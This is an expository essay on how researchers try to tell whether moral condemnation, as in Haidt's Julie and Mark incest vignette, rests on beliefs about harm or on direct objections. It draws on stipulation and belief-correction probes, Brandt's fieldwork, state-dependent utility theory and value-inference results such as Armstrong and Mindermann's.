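# Testing Whether Moral Condemnation Rests on Beliefs About Harm or on Values: Stated Consequences, Corrected Beliefs and Informed Judgment

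## What condemnation leaves open about beliefs and values

People who call an act wrong may believe that it harms someone, or object to it whatever its effects, or both. Their condemnation can sound the same in every case, so psychologists and philosophers have devised several kinds of question to identify the reasons for it. The best-known test case is a short story published by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in 2001. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reproduces it in full. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother of college age, are travelling in France on summer vacation. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide that it might be fun to have sex. Julie already takes the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They both enjoy it, but decide not to do it again and tell nobody. Sharing the secret brings them closer. Haidt then asked whether it was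 OK for them to do this.

Most readers answer that it was not. Suppose that three of them, Anna, Ben and Clara, each rate the act eight out of ten for wrongness. Anna expects the siblings to suffer later, through regret or a family quarrel, despite how the story ends. That is her only objection, and she would stop condemning the act if she became sure that nobody would suffer. Ben accepts that Julie and Mark come out of it unhurt but condemns them anyway, because he thinks brothers and sisters must not have sex. Clara reaches eight through a combination of the two objections: she expects some harm, though less than Anna does, and she objects to incest as such, though less strongly than Ben.

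Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which reader is which, and more verdicts of the same sort may not help. If the three judged another pair of siblings in another country, Anna would probably expect damage there too, while Ben would see the same rule broken. This is an identifiability tie, in which two or more combinations of beliefs and values predict the same judgments, so the judgments alone don't show which combination a reader holds.

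A harm belief is a belief that an act causes, or risks causing, harm to someone. A direct objection is the part of a person's condemnation that would remain if they truly believed the act was harmless. Anna's condemnation rests entirely on a harm belief, Ben's is entirely direct objection, and Clara's is a mixture of the two, in proportions she may not know herself.

When people are asked why they condemn an act, they can give different kinds of reasons without showing how much each one matters. Royzman and colleagues report that in their earlier studies, people who condemned incest mentioned likely emotional harm, but also the incest taboo or the act's being inherently wrong. Some added that the siblings were impulsive or irresponsible. Clara could sincerely give both of her reasons and still have no idea how much of her condemnation would remain if she gave one up.

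Asking directly about the harm belief helps more. In a 1993 study of other taboo acts, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked participants whether the act hurt anyone, and if so whom and how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts. Ben would answer no, but Anna and Clara would both answer yes. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to learn what each would think of the act if she no longer expected the harm.

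A direct objection to one act can still depend on beliefs about harm in general. Royzman and colleagues cite Taylor and Wolfram's 1968 observation that a person may hold to a principle such as truth-telling in the belief that keeping it serves the general good, even where nobody can see how. Ben may hold the incest taboo in this way, because he thinks that families depend on it. He would still condemn Julie and Mark after learning that they had harmed no one, so his objection to their act counts as direct. Yet evidence about families in general might change his mind, and asking only about Julie and Mark would not reveal this.

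### Why the difference matters

Evidence can correct a mistaken belief about harm, but a person who objects to the act itself can accept all of that evidence and still condemn the act. Suppose a legislator deciding whether to keep a ban on sex between adult siblings knows only that most voters support it. If the voters resemble Anna, good research on what happens to such siblings could end their support for the ban. If they resemble Ben, the research is irrelevant to their objection, and the legislator has to decide whether a majority's objection to a private act justifies a criminal law.

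People in a moral dispute can misread each other in the same way. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues published a comparison of orthodox Hindus living around an old temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Americans living near the University of Chicago. One of the cases was a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Hindu participants thought this was a serious moral transgression, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Shweder's team took this as evidence that the Hindus' morality reached well beyond harm, injustice and rights. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues disagreed, pointing out that the Hindu participants believed fish was a "hot" food that would stir the widow's sexual appetite. They believed she might then have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. An American who defends the widow's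 freedom to eat what she likes has not yet addressed these beliefs.

Turiel's reply is a good one, but it shows only that the Hindu participants had a harm belief, not that they would have approved of the widow's meals without it. Some of them may, like Clara, also have had a direct objection. Turiel's later work gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In a 1991 study with Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb, many American students judged incest wrong in any country, whatever the law, and typically justified this by appealing to psychological normality, biological or religious order, or custom rather than to harm.

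A value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, judgments or answers, faces the same ambiguity. If the system records Anna's verdict as a value, it will keep treating harmless cases as bad on her behalf, though she would not mind them. If it records Ben's verdict as a prediction of harm, it will set his objection aside once it has evidence that no harm will follow, though he never predicted any.

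### Three kinds of probe

Researchers have tried three ways of finding out how a person would judge an act if they didn't believe it was harmful. The simplest is a stipulation probe, a question or story that states the consequences of an act and asks for a judgment that takes them as given. One such question is "Suppose that nobody, including Julie and Mark, ever suffers in any way from what they did. Was it still wrong?" Haidt's story is also a stipulation probe. It includes two contraceptives to rule out a pregnancy, and the pair's secrecy and closeness to rule out damage to the relationship or the family.

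In a belief-correction probe, the researcher gives people evidence about real consequences and measures whether their beliefs and condemnation change. After showing participants a summary of findings about adult siblings who had sex, a researcher might ask, "How likely do you now think it is that such siblings suffer lasting damage, and how wrong do you now think the act is?" The researcher needs both answers because, if neither the belief nor the condemnation changes, the probe gives no evidence about whether participants object to the act directly.

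In an informed-judgment probe, a researcher asks what a person would judge with full information and careful thought, or tries to bring that judgment about. The researcher might ask directly, "If you knew everything about what such acts do to people, and had thought it over carefully, would you still call this one wrong?" This question doesn't specify the facts, so the researcher avoids telling Anna something she finds unbelievable, but Anna has to predict her own judgment.

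Residual condemnation is the condemnation people still express after a researcher has told them that an act caused no harm or corrected their belief that it did. Researchers can read it as direct objection only if the person has really given up the belief in harm. If Anna is told that nobody suffered but doesn't believe it, she will go on condemning Julie and Mark, and her answers will look exactly like Ben's.

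Residual condemnation also differs from moral dumbfounding, for which the story became famous. Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy used that term in 2000 for people who keep a moral judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it, as many of their participants seemed to do. Ben is not dumbfounded, because he can state a reason, that siblings must not have sex. He would be dumbfounded only if he stopped thinking this was a reason and still condemned the siblings. Royzman and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, point out that most Western ethical traditions offer grounds for condemning the siblings even if they caused no harm in this case. The siblings may have broken a duty, shown a flaw of character, or broken a rule that does good when everybody keeps it.

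### Duncker, Asch and Brandt

The idea that an apparent moral difference may be a factual one predates all of these experiments. Karl Duncker belonged to the Gestalt school of psychology, which held that people grasp a thing as part of a whole and that its meaning depends on its place in that whole. In 1939 he used this view against ethical relativists, who argued from the variety of moral codes that peoples differ in their basic values. Duncker thought the relativists had compared outward acts and neglected their situational meanings, that is, how the people concerned understood what they were doing. If two peoples judge an act differently and also understand it differently, they may share a principle and disagree only about what the act is. Solomon Asch developed the argument in his 1952 social psychology textbook and called it relational determination, which is the subject of *Relational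 Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021).

The American philosopher Richard Brandt admired Asch's critique and wanted to know how far it applied. Brandt (1967), in *Ethical Relativism*, illustrates the kind of case Duncker and Asch had in mind with two groups, one that approves of children killing their parents at a certain stage of feebleness and one that abhors it. If the first group thinks the killing is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife, both groups may hold that children should do whatever their parents' long-run welfare requires. Brandt called a disagreement "fundamental" only if it would survive complete agreement about the properties of the act. A fundamental disagreement between two groups therefore parallels a direct objection in one person, since both remain when the facts are no longer in dispute.

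Published ethnographies seldom recorded enough of people's factual beliefs to settle whether any disagreement was of this kind, so Brandt did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published it in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, by John Doris, Stephen Stich and two coauthors, describes his most discussed finding. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, kept them on a string as "pets" and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference from the attitude he expected of white Americans. The Hopi did not think that animals feel no pain, and he found no belief that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife, or any other belief about the cosmos that would make the play less cruel than it looked. He concluded that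 the two groups differed in basic attitude.

Readers condemn what Julie and Mark do even though the story contains no harm, whereas the people in Brandt's case knew that the birds could suffer and did not condemn the play. Brandt's case therefore bears on how much weight people give to a harm they acknowledge, which can vary as much as their beliefs or their direct objections. Brandt also argued by elimination, so his conclusion could be wrong if he failed to check a relevant belief.

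Michele Moody-Adams raised a more general objection in 1997. Borrowing Duncker's notion of situational meaning, she argued that practices and words have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider can never be certain that the two sides are judging the same thing. On this view, Brandt could not know that rough play with a captive bird was the same act to a Hopi parent as to a reader in Chicago. Doris and Alexandra Plakias took up her argument in 2008, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains a shorter reply. Doris and his coauthors say that careful observation and interviewing can justify confidence about what people value. They add that if Moody-Adams were right, those who expect informed people to agree in the end could not appeal to the evidence either. The second point is fair in debate, but it doesn't support Brandt's finding, which depends on the first point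 and therefore on how well Brandt understood his informants.

Doris and his coauthors side with Brandt, citing an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to fight. In the other, he had stolen a car. Southern employers answered the manslaughter letter more sympathetically than northern ones did, but the theft letter produced no regional difference. Doris and his coauthors find it hard to imagine that agreeing on any fact would close the gap between the regions. But northern employers may have thought the man more likely to be violent again, and the sympathy in their replies doesn't show whether they did. A study by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) comes closer to what Brandt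 wanted because it held the harm constant. Rural Mayan people in Chiapas did not judge a harmful action worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm, whereas urban Mayan people nearby did.

Brandt remained wary of his own method. In *Ethical Relativism* he asks whether incest is the same thing in societies with different beliefs about its effects. An interviewer can ask about incest in the abstract and rule out those differences, which amounts to a stipulation probe. But Brandt expected that an informant would probably not understand the question, and that the answer would be unreliable.

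## What a change in the facts could reveal in theory

Some simple arithmetic shows why removing the harm ought to separate Anna, Ben and Clara. Let d be the strength of a person's direct objection to an act, p the probability they give to its harming someone, and k the weight they put on that harm. Their condemnation, C, is then

C = d + k·p

Suppose that k is 10 for all three readers and that, to keep the numbers simple, each scores Julie and Mark's act at seven out of ten instead of eight. Anna has no direct objection but thinks harm is 70 percent likely. Clara has a direct objection of four and thinks harm is 30 percent likely. Ben expects no harm.

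| Reader | d | p | k·p | C | C once p is truly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Clara | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

All three start at seven. Once they truly believe that the act is harmless, their scores are zero, four and seven, which are their direct objections. The researcher doesn't have to know k, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

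The model is crude. It treats harm as having a fixed size, but people also care how bad the harm would be. The straight line also can't hold all the way up a ten-point scale, because Clara would have to give a score of fourteen if she became certain of harm. Her answers would flatten out near the top, and she would seem to care less about harm than she does. This doesn't matter at the lower probabilities in the table.

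### When a belief changes only partly

Suppose Anna reads that nobody suffered but only half believes it. Her p falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and her score from 7 to 3.5. A researcher who assumes she believed the story will record a direct objection of 3.5, nearly as strong as Clara's, although Anna has none.

The researcher can repair this by asking Anna how likely she thinks harm is, both before and after she reads the story. If C′ and p′ are her later answers, then

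k = (C − C′) / (p − p′)

d = C − k·p

For Anna, k = (7 − 3.5) / (0.7 − 0.35) = 10, and d = 7 − 10 × 0.7 = 0. The probe now gives the right answer even though she never fully accepted the story. But it has to change her belief somewhat, because if p and p′ are equal, the formula for k divides by zero and the researcher can't tell how much of her score depends on the harm. Ben is an exception because his p was zero from the start, so his score is already his direct objection.

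Measuring the belief doesn't help if the person misreports how strongly she condemns the act. Suppose Clara reads some evidence and her p falls by half, from 0.3 to 0.15. Her honest score would now be 5.5. But she suspects the researcher would like her to relent, so she takes off another 1.5 and says 4. This is a demand effect, a change in answers caused by what respondents think the researcher wants or allows. The formulas now give k = (7 − 4) / 0.15 = 20 and d = 7 − 20 × 0.3 = 1. The researcher concludes that six of Clara's seven points rest on a belief about harm, when only three do.

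If a person understates the second score by s, the estimate of d is too low by s·p / (p − p′). The less of the original belief the evidence removes, the larger the error. The evidence removed half of Clara's belief, so understating her score by 1.5 points out of politeness produced an error of three points. If it had removed only a tenth, understating the score by 0.3 would have produced the same error. The test is therefore very fragile when the evidence barely changes people's minds, even if everyone answers almost honestly.

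Asking a third time can help, but only if the shading stays the same. Suppose Clara reads more evidence, her p falls to 0.05, and she again takes 1.5 off her honest score, giving 3 instead of 4.5. Between her last two answers, her score fell by 1 and her p by 0.1, so k is 10, and her unshaded first answer then gives d = 4. If she instead takes off 2.5 this time, because the additional evidence makes the researcher's wishes more obvious, her three scores are 7, 4 and 2. These lie on a straight line with a slope of 20, so the researcher could not tell from them that the estimate is wrong.

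### What a probe has to assume

For a change in the facts to reveal a direct objection, five things have to be true:

1. The person accepts the new fact, or the researcher measures how far they accept it.
2. The person's other beliefs about the case stay the same.
3. The person's values, d and k, stay the same.
4. The person reports both the belief and the condemnation sincerely.
5. The condemnation did not itself produce the belief in harm.

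The requirement that other beliefs stay the same is called information equivalence. It can fail when a writer rules out pregnancy by giving the couple two kinds of contraception, and a reader infers that they planned the act. If Anna now thinks that harm is impossible but adds two points of condemnation for the planning, she scores the act at 2, and the researcher mistakes this for an objection to incest.

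Evidence can also change the values it was meant to reveal. A summary of research on adult siblings might include interviews with couples who seem decent and happy. If Clara's direct objection softens from 4 to 2.5 as she reads, while her p falls to 0.15, she will sincerely give a score of 4. She gave the same score earlier out of politeness, so the researcher again estimates her direct objection at 1, which is too low for her view both before and after reading.

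Sincerity matters for the question about harm as well. If Anna's p is really 0.35 after reading, but she says 0.2 so as not to seem stubborn, the formulas give k = 7 and d = 2.1, which wrongly implies that she has a direct objection.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Consider a fourth reader, David, who puts no weight on harm (k = 0) and has a direct objection of seven. He also thinks harm is 70 percent likely, because he feels that anything so wrong must end badly. A sympathetic portrait of the siblings halves his objection to 3.5, and because he now objects less, he also thinks harm is less likely, so his p drops to 0.35. All four of his answers match Anna's. The formulas return k = 10 and d = 0, so the researcher wrongly attributes all of David's condemnation to a belief about harm instead of to his direct objection.

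People do sometimes believe what suits them. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) cites a large economic literature on motivated beliefs, in which people overrate their own skill or the chances of political events they want. David is biased towards beliefs that would justify his verdict, rather than ones he wants to be true, so this literature makes his case plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

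David is also a problem for the test when the evidence fails to persuade him. Each time a researcher rules out one harm, David may think of another, so his p never falls. Many researchers use a credulity check, in which they ask respondents whether they believe the facts stated in the story, and some would drop David for failing it. If people with strong direct objections are the ones who keep finding new harms, the remaining sample will contain too few of them.

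### Risk, and rules that usually prevent harm

A person can accept that an act did no harm and still condemn it for the risk. Most people would condemn a man who drove home drunk, even if they knew he had hit nobody. Anna may accept that Julie and Mark were not harmed but think that, on the night, they had a 70 percent chance of hurting each other. If p in her judgment is the chance of harm at the time of the act, the good outcome doesn't lower it, and she will still say seven. Her remaining condemnation rests on a belief about harm, because such a belief can be about a risk. To remove it, the researcher would have to state that the act could not have hurt anyone and that the siblings knew this, which is harder to believe than that they were lucky.

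If Ben supports the incest taboo because he thinks that families depend on it, his direct objection has two parts:

d = e + m·g

Ben gives probability g to families suffering if siblings were generally free to have sex, m is the weight he puts on that, and e is the rest of d. With e = 1, m = 10 and g = 0.6, d = 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7. Telling Ben that Julie and Mark hurt nobody doesn't change g, so d stays at 7. If he became convinced that families do just as well without the taboo, g would fall to 0 and d to 1. To detect that six-point drop, a researcher has to ask about a society in which sex between siblings is common and harmless, rather than about Julie and Mark alone.

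### Inferring beliefs from bets

Economists faced a version of this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If someone would rather win money if it rains than if it is sunny, they seem to think rain is more likely. The standard theory of such inferences, which Leonard Savage developed in 1954, yields a single set of probabilities only if we assume that money is worth the same to the person whatever happens. When that assumption fails, economists call the person's utility state-dependent.

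Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. She would enjoy extra money more if he recovered. Suppose she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovery, and a euro would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. She will be indifferent between winning one euro if he recovers and two euros if he doesn't. An observer who assumes that a euro is always worth the same to her will conclude that she puts the chance of recovery at two thirds. When Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter, Savage agreed it was serious and said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

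More bets of the same kind won't separate a person's probabilities from their values, as Baccelli (2019) shows with a short proof in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. A bet's appeal depends on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of the winnings in that state, so different probabilities fit the same choices if the values are rescaled to keep every product the same. In his example, a person is indifferent about which of two events a prize depends on. The usual reading is that both events have a probability of one half. But one could instead have a probability of one third, provided that winnings are worth twice as much if it happens as they are if the other does.

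The harm term in the model, k·p, has the same ambiguity. Anna's seven points could come from k = 10 and p = 0.7, from k = 7 and p = 1, or from k = 20 and p = 0.35. A researcher who brings p to zero can ignore this, because the product is then zero in every case, but one who only lowers p has to know by how much. Economists in Savage's tradition try to measure beliefs without asking people about them, while a psychologist can ask but has to trust the answer.

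A product of zero is also ambiguous. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Money would mean nothing to him if she died, so he sees no point in betting on her death. An observer following Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. Similarly, a person who doesn't condemn an act may expect no harm from it or may give the harm no weight. Brandt had to determine which explanation applied to the Hopi before concluding that they gave the birds' suffering less weight.

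### Asking what people would choose

One solution is to add hypothetical questions. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) gives the example of a football fan deciding whether to watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. He doesn't know whether it will rain, but he can say in advance what he would do given a 15 percent chance of rain, and might decide to stay at home unless the forecast is below 10 percent. Because these questions state the probabilities, his answers show what each outcome is worth to him in rain and in sunshine. His actual choices depend on those values multiplied by his own probabilities, so dividing the products by the values gives the probabilities.

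Karni and Schmeidler prove that this procedure yields a single set of probabilities, provided that each kind of weather makes some difference to the fan's preferences. They must assume that his hypothetical and actual preferences agree whenever two options differ in only one kind of weather, and that he can compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home in the sunshine. They admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that last choice.

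A better-known paper, *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* by Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), makes a similar assumption, that a person's actual preferences are consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. Its result is weaker than that of the earlier Karni–Schmeidler system, which guarantees a unique answer about what the person believes. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that the 1983 method doesn't guarantee this because the hypothetical probabilities are chosen arbitrarily.

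A stipulation probe works in much the same way. Suppose Clara scores the act at 4 when told there was no chance of harm and at 9 when told the chance was one half. Then d = 4 and k = 10, and her original score of 7 implies that she had put the chance at 0.3, even though the researcher never asked for her estimate. But the inference fails if Clara applies different values to "suppose" questions than to real cases, or doesn't really suppose what she is asked to.

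Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution to the economists' problem has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices, as these do. If he is right, researchers could not replace judgments of unlikely stories with more observations of real verdicts unless they made further assumptions.

### Learning from new information

The method in Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) more closely resembles belief-correction probes. Lu compares the choices people make under two treatments, one strictly more informative than the other, and shows that the pattern of choices can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. He assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that information changes their beliefs but not their tastes, according to UC Irvine's notice for his talk, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016). Clara violated the second assumption when the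 interviews softened her objection. Tsakas also objects that the method needs many independent observations, which nobody can collect for a one-off event such as a particular husband's recovery.

Tsakas's own method is to ask about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the paralysed husband has a 50 percent chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares very much whether he recovers, but once she knows the outcome, she doesn't care which one he took. She can therefore say without distortion how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovered, and how likely if he didn't. Suppose she answers two thirds and one quarter. The first answer means she thinks the drug doubles his chance of recovery, and the second means she thinks it cuts his chance of staying paralysed to a third of what it would be on the placebo. Both answers can be true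 only if she believes he has a 40 percent chance of recovery on the placebo and an 80 percent chance on the drug.

In principle, a researcher could measure Anna's belief about harm indirectly in this way, without asking her a question she may think has a respectable answer. It would be difficult, though, to find a fact that is connected with the harm but has no moral significance for her.

### Irrational people and changed environments

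All of these results assume that people's choices follow from their beliefs and values by a known rule. Without such a rule, inferring beliefs and values from choices is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI system that observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function, a numerical score for what they want. They call whatever turns the reward function into behaviour a planner. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, including false beliefs.

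They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Seeing how the person would act in every possible situation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the AI system has this information. In the siblings case, a perverse observer could hold that Anna approves of incest and always says the opposite of what she thinks. Every answer she gives, before and after any correction, fits this theory.

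The theory that Anna always says the opposite of what she thinks is hard to reject as needlessly complicated, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure it is about as simple as the theory that she means what she says. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd readings are close to the simplest possible, such as that a person wants nothing and merely happens to act in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible readings are more complicated than these, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

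The theorem shows that anyone inferring people's values needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It also shows that observation alone can't supply these assumptions, though it doesn't show that people's values are unknowable. "Clara answers sincerely" is one such assumption. Researchers can collect evidence about whether people answer sincerely, but they need some other assumption about how people answer to interpret it.

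Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what an observer can infer from people's behaviour by assuming that they pursue their goals well. Even with that assumption, behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to identify their preferences and beliefs. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with two situations and two actions has 11 unknowns, but behaviour supplies only two numbers. An observer can add an imaginary bonus for reaching a situation and subtract it again on leaving, and the altered rewards will predict exactly the same behaviour. But they predict different behaviour if the consequences of actions change, which is why experiments can help. Rawat and Rust report that Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different consequences reveals their rewards,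 up to a constant added to all of them.

This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that more environments need not help, because they allow any planner, while Cao and his coauthors rule out the planners that cause the problem. A result in Baccelli's 2019 paper is similar to Cao's. If the probabilities of the possible outcomes vary enough from one option to another, choices can reveal both beliefs and utilities, but only if the utilities don't change with the probabilities.

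Methods that rely on changed environments usually also assume what economists call rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real odds. A study of condemnation can't assume this, because Anna's belief about the odds may be false and is one of the things in question. If the real consequences changed and she didn't hear about it, she would give the same verdict as before, so the study needs a change in her belief.

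An observer can drop the assumption of rational expectations if the person's goals are already known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances, because it is safe to assume that a server wants to win the game. The researcher can't make a similar assumption about Anna, because her values are what the study is trying to find out. The researcher has to learn her beliefs from her own answers, or infer them from evidence that there is good reason to think she accepted.

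## Stories that say nobody was harmed

Before he wrote about Julie and Mark, Haidt worked with Koller and Dias on the 1993 study in which they asked people whether taboo acts hurt anyone. *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* (Haidt, 1992) gives a longer account of the study.

The team interviewed 360 people, half adults and half children aged ten to twelve. They came from Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in the richer south of Brazil, and Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city, half came from a high social class and half from a low one, and the upper-class adults were all university students.

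In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In others, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Philadelphia's Board of Education would not let the researchers read the kissing story to children in its schools, so those children heard about a boy who makes himself vomit so he can eat more candy.

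The interviewer asked for a verdict on the act, then about harm, then whether seeing it would bother the participant and whether anyone should stop or punish the actor. Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often did this and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were all right or one was bad. Haidt took wanting to interfere and refusing to accept the custom anywhere as the marks of moral condemnation.

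The table gives the adults' answers as percentages, averaged over the flag, promise, dog and kissing stories. The two right-hand columns count only cases in which the person said that the act hurt nobody but that seeing it would bother them.

| Adults | Stop or punish | Wrong anywhere | Stop or punish, if no victim but bothered | Wrong anywhere, if no victim but bothered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 60 | 66 | 65 | 76 |
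| Recife, students | 31 | 22 | 51 | 29 |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 49 | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 27 | 22 | 32 | 19 |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 59 | 57 | 75 | 53 |
| Philadelphia, students | 18 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

Lower-class adults in all three cities usually condemned these acts, as Ben would, even when they saw no victim. The Philadelphia students hardly ever did. In about a quarter of their responses, they said the act would bother them but wasn't wrong, that nobody should interfere, and that countries could differ about it. Among the adults, class mattered more than country. But in Philadelphia the effects of class and race can't be separated, because all the lower-class participants there were Black and all the upper-class ones were White.

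Haidt concluded that many people's morality covers disgust and disrespect as well as harm. The figures support him, but the right-hand columns don't show how condemnation changes when people stop believing that someone was harmed. This is because he left out both the cases with a victim, which probably lowers the percentages, and the cases that bothered nobody, which probably raises them.

The other reservation is that the harm question concerned one woman and one flag, while the question on foreign customs asked people to imagine a country where many people do the same. Someone in Recife could truthfully say that the woman hurt nobody and still believe that a country will be harmed if its citizens treat the flag this way. That person objects directly to the woman's act, but the objection depends on a further belief about harm, as Ben's might.

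### An interviewer who argues back

In the interviews that Haidt, Björklund and Murphy held in 2000, participants read about Julie and Mark, gave a verdict and offered a reason. The interviewer then played devil's advocate and argued against that reason. If a participant mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer replied that the pair had used two kinds of contraception, and if a participant expected emotional damage, that the story ruled it out. The interviewer also argued that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

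According to Royzman and colleagues, 20 percent of participants accepted the siblings' act at first and 32 percent did by the end. The other 68 percent still condemned it, and many of them said they couldn't explain why. Haidt inferred that their verdict had come from immediate revulsion rather than from the reasons they gave.

Psychologists have relied a good deal on these interviews, though the study involved only about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The rise from 20 to 32 percent therefore represents about four people. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described the work in *Moral dumbfounding*, part of a Lund University report series, but it never appeared in peer-reviewed form. In his doctoral thesis, *It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!*, McHugh (2018) found no other direct evidence for dumbfounding before his own studies.

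The interviewers assumed that the students accepted the act as harmless. When a student said that Julie and Mark would suffer, the interviewers took this to mean that the student had forgotten what the story said, although the student could just as well have remembered it and not believed it.

They were also strict about what counted as a reason. In another task, the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice and invited the student to drink. Students who still refused after hearing that the insect carried no germs counted as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues object that the unpleasantness of drinking the juice is a good reason not to drink it. Ben would also look dumbfounded by this standard when he says that siblings must not have sex, because an interviewer who accepts only harm as a reason would hear this as "it's just wrong".

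### Students who did not believe the story

Royzman and colleagues first checked whether students believed the story's claims. They gave the story to 24 undergraduates without asking for a verdict, and had them rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. Most were willing to believe that Julie and Mark would keep the secret, and the average rating for that claim was 83. The average was 37 for the claim that they would never do it again, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of the four claims at 40 or below.

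Nobody had asked these students to condemn anything, so they had no public verdict to defend. But this was disbelief on a first reading, and Haidt's team could reply that the interviewer's arguments were meant to remove it.

The second study therefore repeated the interview with 28 students and added to the story that the siblings had no regrets. Twenty-one students objected to the act. They chose their reasons from a list of five possible harms and could add their own. They could also choose a sixth statement, that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. The interviewer then went through the siblings' precautions and ended by saying that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur."

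None of the 19 objectors who heard this speech changed their verdict, but they quickly gave up their reasons. The average number of harms a student cited fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 objectors chose the statement that they had no strong reason, two before the speech and 13 after. Most objectors were dumbfounded by the standard of the 2000 interviews.

In the credulity check that followed, all 21 objectors said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 couldn't believe the relationship would be unharmed. The interviewer pointed out to 17 of them that this didn't fit with having dropped their reasons, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped them. Some couldn't explain why they had, but most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody could suffer.

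Such pressure can hide a direct objection as well as a harm belief. Ten of the students had offered reasons about rules, for example that incest is immoral in itself. The interviewer's speech about harm gave them no cause to abandon these, but seven of the ten later said that they had no strong reason. They seem to have thought the interviewer wanted to hear only about harm. So a devil's advocate who insists that nobody suffered can make both Anna and Ben appear to have no reasons for their judgments.

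Students' explanations of their own behaviour may be unreliable, especially when they are talking to an interviewer who has just caught them in an inconsistency, because saying "I felt pressured" lets them save face. Their answers to the credulity check are better evidence, because they went against what the interviewer had been telling them all along.

Five of the seven students who accepted the act also couldn't believe that it would have no bad consequences, so expecting something bad to come of an act isn't enough to make a person condemn it. Those who accepted the act and those who objected differed much more on whether they could believe that the relationship would survive. Six of the seven who accepted the act could believe this, compared with only two of the 21 objectors. A general question about bad consequences may be too vague to pick up the particular harm people have in mind.

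### How many accept the story and still condemn the act?

In Royzman and colleagues' third study, 53 students read the story and gave a verdict, and 36 of them condemned the act. Four weeks later, the students answered the credulity questions and chose between two principles, that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or that it is wrong even if it harms nobody.

The published percentages and correlations imply that 31 of the 36 students who couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences had condemned the act, compared with five of the 17 who could believe it. A researcher who assumed that everyone accepted the story would have counted 68 percent of the sample as objecting directly to the act, but only 29 percent of those who said they could accept the story had condemned the act.

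This second figure is probably too low for students in general. At least 14 of the 17 who accepted the story held that breaking a norm is wrong only if it does harm, compared with fewer than half of the others. As David's case suggested, excluding people who doubted the story also excludes many who have direct objections.

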